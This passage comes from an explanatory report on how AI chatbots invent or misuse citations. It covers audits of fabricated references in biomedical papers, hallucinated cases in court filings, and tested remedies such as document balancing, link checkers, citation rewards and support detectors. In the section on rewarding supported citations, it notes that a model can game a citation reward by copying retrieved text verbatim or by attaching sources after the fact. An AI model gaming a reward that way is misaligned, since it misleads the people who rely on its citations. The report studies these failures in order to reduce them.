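| Mainstream views, debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Mainstream views, single adviser | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views, debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Sceptical views, single adviser | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy in both groups, although its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant among sceptics. Debate also made participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, but they remained overconfident.

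A one-sided case with citations can persuade people even when it is wrong. When participants began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of sessions ended with the right answer. Hearing both sides gave some protection. Participants with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the adviser was wrong. Judging by the session counts, participants finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as a debate, and a more accurate one would do better. A good chatbot may well be right more often than that on settled medical questions.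 Seeing two sides is most useful when readers have little reason to trust a single answer.

The debates also differed from a list of pros and cons in ways that probably helped. Each adviser could attack the other's weak points, and the participant could ask about them, whereas a list puts pros beside cons without rebuttals. The participants also had to decide whether a specific claim was true, which directed their attention to the strength of the evidence. A reader who only compares the columns may count the points instead. Rahman and colleagues did not test a fixed list, so their result supports having opposing advisers rebut each other more than it supports equal columns.

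### Invented references in journals

Authors who use a model to find references are also readers of its output, and some of the references they failed to check have been published. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit covered about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical research, from January 2023 to February 18, 2026.

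The team's software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the cited details. If they did not match, it searched for the title in four databases, including Google Scholar. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that the team counted a reference as fabricated only if no database contained the work. A real work with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

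The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, and 91% of those papers contained only one or two. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026, when one paper in 277 had at least one. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Topaz's team could not establish what caused the rise in fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) notes that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, but deliberate misconduct and companies that sell fake papers could also have contributed.

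Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much larger number in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a preprint from the same month. They examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and three repositories for preprints and working papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), and estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Their method does not identify individual fabrications. It looks for each title in large databases and records the share that it can't find. Some references failed this test long before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers subtract that earlier rate:

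Estimated invented references = untraceable references now − untraceable references expected from the earlier rate

For example, if 1.0% of titles had been untraceable in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, the method would attribute 0.3% of references to language models. The actual estimates for August 2025 were 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities. The data ended that month, and the annual total assumes that the trend continued until December.

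### Why the totals differ

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two studies. Both covered about 2.5 million papers, but their totals are less comparable than that suggests.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 | Four collections, 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | Those with an identifier | Those that look like academic works |
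| What counts | A mismatched identifier and a title in no database | The rise in untraceable titles above the earlier rate |
| Result | 4,046 references over three years | 146,932 estimated for 2025 |

The wider range of papers explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found there in three years. They evidently scaled this figure up from a 10% sample of recent papers.

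Identifiers probably explain much of the rest. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* team could examine an invented reference only if it had another work's number. The team excluded about 28 million references that had no identifier, and many of those may be invented. (Practical Neurology says that the team required a PubMed identifier, while Badalova and Mayr say that a DOI, the standard number for journal articles, also qualified.) The team also checked how many of the references it flagged were fabricated but did not estimate how many it missed, so its count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

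The preprint's estimate would be too high if something other than language models also made titles harder to trace after 2022, such as more references to works outside the databases. Zhao and colleagues do have evidence that language models were involved, since branches of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references, with a correlation of 0.44. The estimate could also be too low, because the method misses any invented reference that uses a real title. For example, it would miss the Autoformer reference in Niimi's experiment, where a model moved a real paper from a conference to a journal and invented the page numbers.

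This check can also miss fabricated references that other papers have cited. The researchers treat a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, but they found a growing number of entries there that exist only because other papers cite them. Systematic reviews, which doctors use to guide treatment, had already cited some of the fabricated works found in the *Lancet* audit.

Smaller studies show how much the strictness of the check matters. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in computing education research, and manual checks confirmed that 30 were fabricated. Automatic tools are a poor substitute for checking by hand. When Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 genuine ones.

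Studies using different methods have found an increase in papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found 20 such papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 (0.28% of papers) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%).

### What authors and editors let through

Invented references are still far less common in published papers than in raw model output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models without human supervision invented 19.9% to 91.4% of their references. Published rates are lower partly because researchers find many references without a model, but some of the difference must come from authors checking their references. The published figures can't be used to work out how much each contributes.

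Invented references seem to come more from many authors who each missed one or two than from a few who checked nothing. In the preprint's data, the increase in untraceable references was mostly in papers where they made up no more than a tenth of the list. Rates were higher among authors with few earlier publications and those working alone or in small teams, who may know less of the literature or have fewer colleagues to notice a strange title.

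Moderation and peer review removed few of these references. Moderators at arXiv rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still appeared on the site. When bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. Moderators and peer reviewers mainly assess the research, and they have little reason to look up a reference that is formatted correctly.

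### Court filings

In court, the other side has a strong reason to open every source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

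The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin has collected such cases since 2023. His *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), he says legal citations are easy for a model to imitate because they always follow the same template. The article also describes a lawyer who learned that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, after which the judge found seven more.

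Dated totals show how the database has grown. The earliest two come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's own page, and the last from Vaquill, a company blog.

| Date | Cases listed | New listings per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
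| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace of new cases nearly doubled around the end of 2025 and then held at about five a day, so growth appears to have levelled off. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the problem as accelerating, because the US had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both descriptions fit the figures, since a steady rate in 2026 can be much higher than the average for 2025. The table records when cases entered the database, which may be some time after the decision.

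The total is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Volunteers report many of the cases, so a rise may partly reflect more people looking. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases then listed as a tiny share of US litigation, but warns that courts may miss others. People representing themselves account for 60% of the US cases, according to an analysis by the company LawDistrict that Legal Reader summarises. They have no colleague to check a brief and may have no access to a legal database.

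### Real works cited for what they do not say

The two large journal studies count citations to works that do not exist. They would not catch a real trial cited for a finding it never reported, because the title and identifier are correct. Zhao and colleagues say this error is more common than invented references and harder to detect, but they did not measure it. That would have required reading the cited work and comparing it with the sentence citing it, for millions of references.

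Court records offer a partial estimate, because judges and opposing lawyers read the cases cited. Of the 3,609 errors that LawDistrict reviewed, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. In contrast, the Colombian study of raw model answers found far more citations to real provisions that did not support the claim than to invented ones.

Some of that difference comes from what the models were citing. Colombian laws have numbered articles, so a wrong number often matches a real article, while an invented case name usually matches no real case. But some of it must also come from how easy each error is to detect. Anyone can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but showing that a summary of a real case is misleading may take an hour's reading and an argument about what the judge meant. The 26% figure therefore probably understates how common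 misrepresentation is in court filings.

Four of the seven citations in the standing-desk list received no credit. If the office manager copied all seven into a report, a search for nonexistent works would find only one of those four, the invented journal article.

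## Trials of remedies

The office manager could have avoided some of those bad citations by wording the request differently. Preventing others depends on the company that runs the chatbot, which can change what the model reads, how it writes and how software checks the answer afterwards. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, usually one at a time and rarely on lists of pros and cons.

### Asking for less

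A user can ask for "up to three" cons, make the third one optional, or let the model write something like "no well-supported point found". Researchers have tested each of these in some form on other tasks.

Barali and Paudel come closest to testing the first two remedies. They found that a minimum in the schema led to much more padding, while the choice between "up to" and "exactly" made little difference on average, so dropping a hard minimum seems to matter more than softening the wording. Usman found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always used an escape option when they had one, while the open-weight models mostly invented an answer anyway.

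Telling the model that there might be nothing to find may also help. The models Kim and Jung tested made fewer wrong choices when the prompt included a note that there might be no valid option. A user could adapt this as "Give up to three cons. There may be fewer than three with good evidence." None of these experiments tested that wording.

Usman recommends an escape option for every field with a fixed list of choices, and proposes software that flags fields without one. Usman says this software would have caught every case in which a model always invented an answer. But adding the missing option would not have fixed most of those cases, since six open-weight models invented an answer every time even with an escape option. Changing the request only works if the model detects that it has nothing to report, and it does not address weak sources.

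### Balancing what the model reads

An answer can be one-sided because the search results were. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a filter that sits between the search and the model:

1. The search returns 50 documents in order of relevance. A small classifier labels the first 20 as for, against or neutral on the question.
2. The filter keeps the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If it runs short of any kind, it looks further down the list, and if there still aren't enough, it fills the gaps by rank.
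3. An added instruction warns the model that its material may be lopsided. It tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and to reflect the disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

The test used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. The researchers slanted the document collection by adding accurate material that argued only one side. A model judge scored each answer as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against), and the researchers averaged the scores. The table shows the results for the heaviest slant, when the added documents made up about 19% of the debate material on a typical topic.

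| Remedy | Average stance, documents added in favour | Average stance, documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balancing only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing the documents produced most of the improvement, probably because an instruction can't supply arguments that the model hasn't read. Choosing documents for variety was not enough either, because different documents can make different arguments for the same side. When the added documents argued against, a standard method that avoids similar documents selected slightly fewer of them than balancing did, but the answers still leaned against (−0.148).

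An average near zero could also occur if half the answers were strongly for and half strongly against. Another test suggests that individual answers became more two-sided. When the collection contained no slanted documents, a model judge rated the coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the filter and 4.0 without it. Ratings for accuracy and source support barely changed.

The same rule could create false balance on a settled question, because the classifier detects which side a page takes but not how good its evidence is. Suppose a search on whether COVID-19 vaccines reduce severe illness returns 46 pages that say they do, two that deny it and two that are neutral. The filter would give the model two pages for, two against and one neutral, so the pages that deny the benefit would go from 4% of the search results to 40% of what the model reads.

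The instruction offers some protection, because it asks for disagreement only on contested questions. But the model would have to judge whether a question is contested from five documents that no longer reflect the original proportions. Yang and colleagues tested only controversial questions and treated a score of zero as the goal, whereas accurate answers about the vaccines should score close to +1. A product could apply the filter only to contested questions, but the company would have to decide which ones are contested.

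### Choosing the passage first

Another approach is to make the model find its evidence before it writes the claim. In the ALCE benchmark, ChatGPT's citations were far better when it read the passages before answering than when software added citations afterwards.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, make the model list its evidence before answering. After reviewing the documents and its internal knowledge, the model lists exact excerpts and any facts from memory, with a confidence score for each fact from memory. It then writes an answer that cites the items on this list. Asked for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed, the model quotes a document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It then adds from memory that the Dutch capital is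 Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8.

The researchers trained models to do this on examples written by GPT-4o. They set the confidence scores in those examples by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often it answered correctly. They compared the method with six others and report considerable improvements in accuracy, citation recall and the quality of the references.

For a list of pros and cons, this would let software check that each quotation appears on the page, and a con that comes from memory would carry a label instead of a borrowed source. But a model may not settle on its answer in the order it writes. It could still choose a con first and then copy out the one passage that agrees with it. An exact quotation can also mislead if the next sentence on the page qualifies it.

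A stricter rule limits the model to sources its search returned. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a small model reads a passage from a research paper and has to find the work that the passage cites. It must pick a paper it retrieved from an academic index, so it can't invent one. Training rewarded it only for choosing the paper that the original author had cited, although another paper might have supported the passage equally well.

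### Rewarding supported citations

Khan and Bhuyan found that training search agents on correct answers alone did not make their citations more faithful. Several teams have since added a reward for the citations themselves.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used questions that require a chain of facts. A model judge checks whether the answer names each person or thing in the chain, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. The reward is:

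- Wrong final answer: 0
- Right final answer: 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts that pass ÷ the best share among the attempts at that question)

The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, so the model can't gain by citing everything. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, the larger of two models answered 24.8% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 18.9% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. Asking for evidence seems to have improved the model's research, but these scores measure accuracy, not whether the citations supported the answers. The reward's standard for citations is also loose, since the best attempt earns the full bonus even if only one fact in five passes. And the reward needs a known right answer, which a request for three cons doesn't have.

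In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write long reports, which have no single right answer. Another model drew up a checklist from search results and revised it during training, and a model judge scored each report against it. The training also included a separate reward for citation quality. On questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% during this stage of training, and citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's research tool scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall on the same test.

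The citation reward may not account for all of the improvement. Partway through training, the researchers split the model into two copies and switched off the reward for one. Their final overall scores on this test were almost the same (86.7 without the reward and 86.4 with it). Precision and recall make up half of that score, so a collapse in citation quality would have lowered it. However, both copies had already trained with the reward for 650 steps before the split.

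A model can also game such a reward. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision without improving the report. The model that revises their checklist can add a penalty when it detects this. For pros and cons, a bigger limitation is that the reward depends only on the finished sentence and its source. A model that generates a con first and then finds a page to match gets the same reward as one that took the con from the page. Such training could therefore make post-rationalised citations more accurate without making them less common.

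### Checking and repairing links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, from April 2026, measured how often cited links fail and then tested a repair. Across ten models and research tools, between 5% and 18% of links did not open. The researchers looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By that standard, 3% to 13% of all links were invented. For OpenAI's research tool, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% were invented, so most of its failed links had once led to real pages. The split is approximate because a real page that nobody archived would count as invented.

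In one trial, three models answered 435 expert questions with access to a link checker. The checker reported whether each address worked, and the models could replace broken ones and check again.

| Model | Failed links before (%) | Failed links after (%) | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

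These are large improvements for a tool of 83 lines of code. But the final rates count only confirmed failures, and the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of the unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true failure rates are probably one or two points higher.

Part of the improvement may also come from citing less. GPT-5.1 proposed about 11 addresses per question with the checker, compared with 46 in the main test on the same collection of questions. The checker also relied on models acting on its warnings. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

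The study did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. Readers can see that a dead link is broken, but if the model replaces it with a working link to a page about something else, the citation will pass the link check and the error will be harder to notice.

### Detecting unsupported claims

Software can catch that error only if it reads the page. *CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese-language test built from the output of a commercial-grade system that answers from retrieved documents. Human annotators found that about 9% of the system's cited statements lacked full support. The test set contains 500 supported and 500 unsupported statements.

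GPT-4o accepted 96.2% of the supported statements but caught only 71.6% of the unsupported ones. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 99.4% and caught 39.4%. Much smaller models did better after training on examples in which GPT-4o had altered the cited document so that it no longer supported the statement. On a similar set of 1,000 statements used during development, a trained Llama 3.1 8B accepted 91.6% of the supported statements and caught 91.2% of the unsupported ones.

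The best detector on an evenly split test may be less convenient in practice, where most citations are good. Here is what these rates would mean for 1,000 citations if 90 were bad:

| | GPT-4o | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations caught | 64 | 82 |
| Bad citations missed | 26 | 8 |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 35 | 76 |

Nearly half of the Llama model's warnings would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each warning, but a product that automatically deleted every flagged con would remove many sound ones. The trained models learned from the same system that produced the test, so they might do worse on another product. The general-purpose models in this comparison are old, and current ones may be better judges. Xu and colleagues label each statement only as supported or not, so a detector trained on their data doesn't identify which part of a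 sentence needs correcting.

Some tools instead show the reader the evidence. *PaperTrail* (2026) matches each claim in an answer about research papers with the most relevant passages. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) also displays evidence for each claim and sorts it by its relation to the claim. A student with experience in the subjects checked all 113 excerpts that participants in its user study might see. Of the excerpts the student considered supporting, the software had labelled 73.5% as supporting. Such displays save the reader from searching a long page, but the reader still has to read the evidence.

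### Two proposals

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research tools keep an audit trail for every claim. The tool would store links between each claim and specific passages, including passages that contradict it, and would check these links while writing. They also propose measuring how many claims have a trail, whether the trails are sound, whether conflicts are visible and how much effort an audit takes. The measure of conflicts is the most relevant to pros and cons, because the usual citation scores do not account for contrary evidence that an answer omits. The paper does not test whether such trails reduce errors.

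Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a way to flag sources with an interest in the claim. An auditor answers four questions about each source:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject, such as selling the product?
- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
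- Does the answer disclose the relationship?

The audit reports an omission if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. If any answer is unknown, the case stays unresolved, so missing information never counts as proof of independence. In the standing-desk list, citing the blog of a shop that sells fixed desks would count as an omission unless the con began "According to a shop that sells fixed desks". The researchers tested their software only on artificial records with the four answers already filled in. It handled all 81 combinations correctly, which shows that it follows its own rules. They state that they have not tested whether anyone can answer the four questions reliably for real web pages, or whether users would benefit.

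### What the remedies cost

Honest refusals can break software. Claude Haiku 4.5's prose replies to PhantomFill's compulsory fields would have done so. In that experiment, GPT-5.5 with an escape option was the only combination of model and format that produced neither invented answers nor broken output. Usman suggests training models to return refusals that software can read, with a status and a reason, as Opus did with the support tickets.

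More cautious answers also contain fewer details. Gong and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for biographies containing only facts it was 100% confident about, and none were fully correct. After they trained the model on answers with the least certain facts removed, 23.6% of its biographies were fully correct, but the biographies were less detailed. Training models to abstain can also make them somewhat less accurate on questions they could have answered, as Shi and colleagues found with school mathematics.

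Users may rate honest answers lower. Search Arena voters preferred longer answers and more citations, so a list with two well-sourced cons might lose to one padded to three, although the votes did not compare padded lists with honest ones. However, when two people compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which was which, they rated the answers with balanced evidence higher on all four measures of quality. Balancing the evidence added about 1.5% to the time needed to write an answer when the classifier ran on a graphics processor, and 16% when it ran on an ordinary processor.

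### One con, five possible faults

Suppose a list includes the con "Standing desks break down sooner than fixed ones", with one link. The citation could have any of five faults: the page doesn't exist, it is about office lighting, it belongs to a shop that sells fixed desks, the model found it only after writing the claim, or a large independent study found the opposite. The table shows estimates of which faults each remedy would catch or prevent, based on how the remedy works.

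| Remedy | Invented page | Page about lighting | Shop's blog | Claim written first | Stronger evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape option or "up to three" | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Balanced evidence | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Passage first | Yes | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
| Citation rewards | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Link check | Yes | No | No | No | No |
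| Support detector | No | Usually | No | No | No |
| Audit trail (proposal) | In principle | In principle | No | No | In principle |
| Source-interest flag (proposal) | No | No | In principle | No | No |

The support detector should run after the link check, because a model that repairs an invented link might replace it with the page about lighting. If the new page is the shop's blog, it will pass both checks, because it exists and contains the claim. The con will then look better sourced than before, even if the independent study shows that it is wrong.
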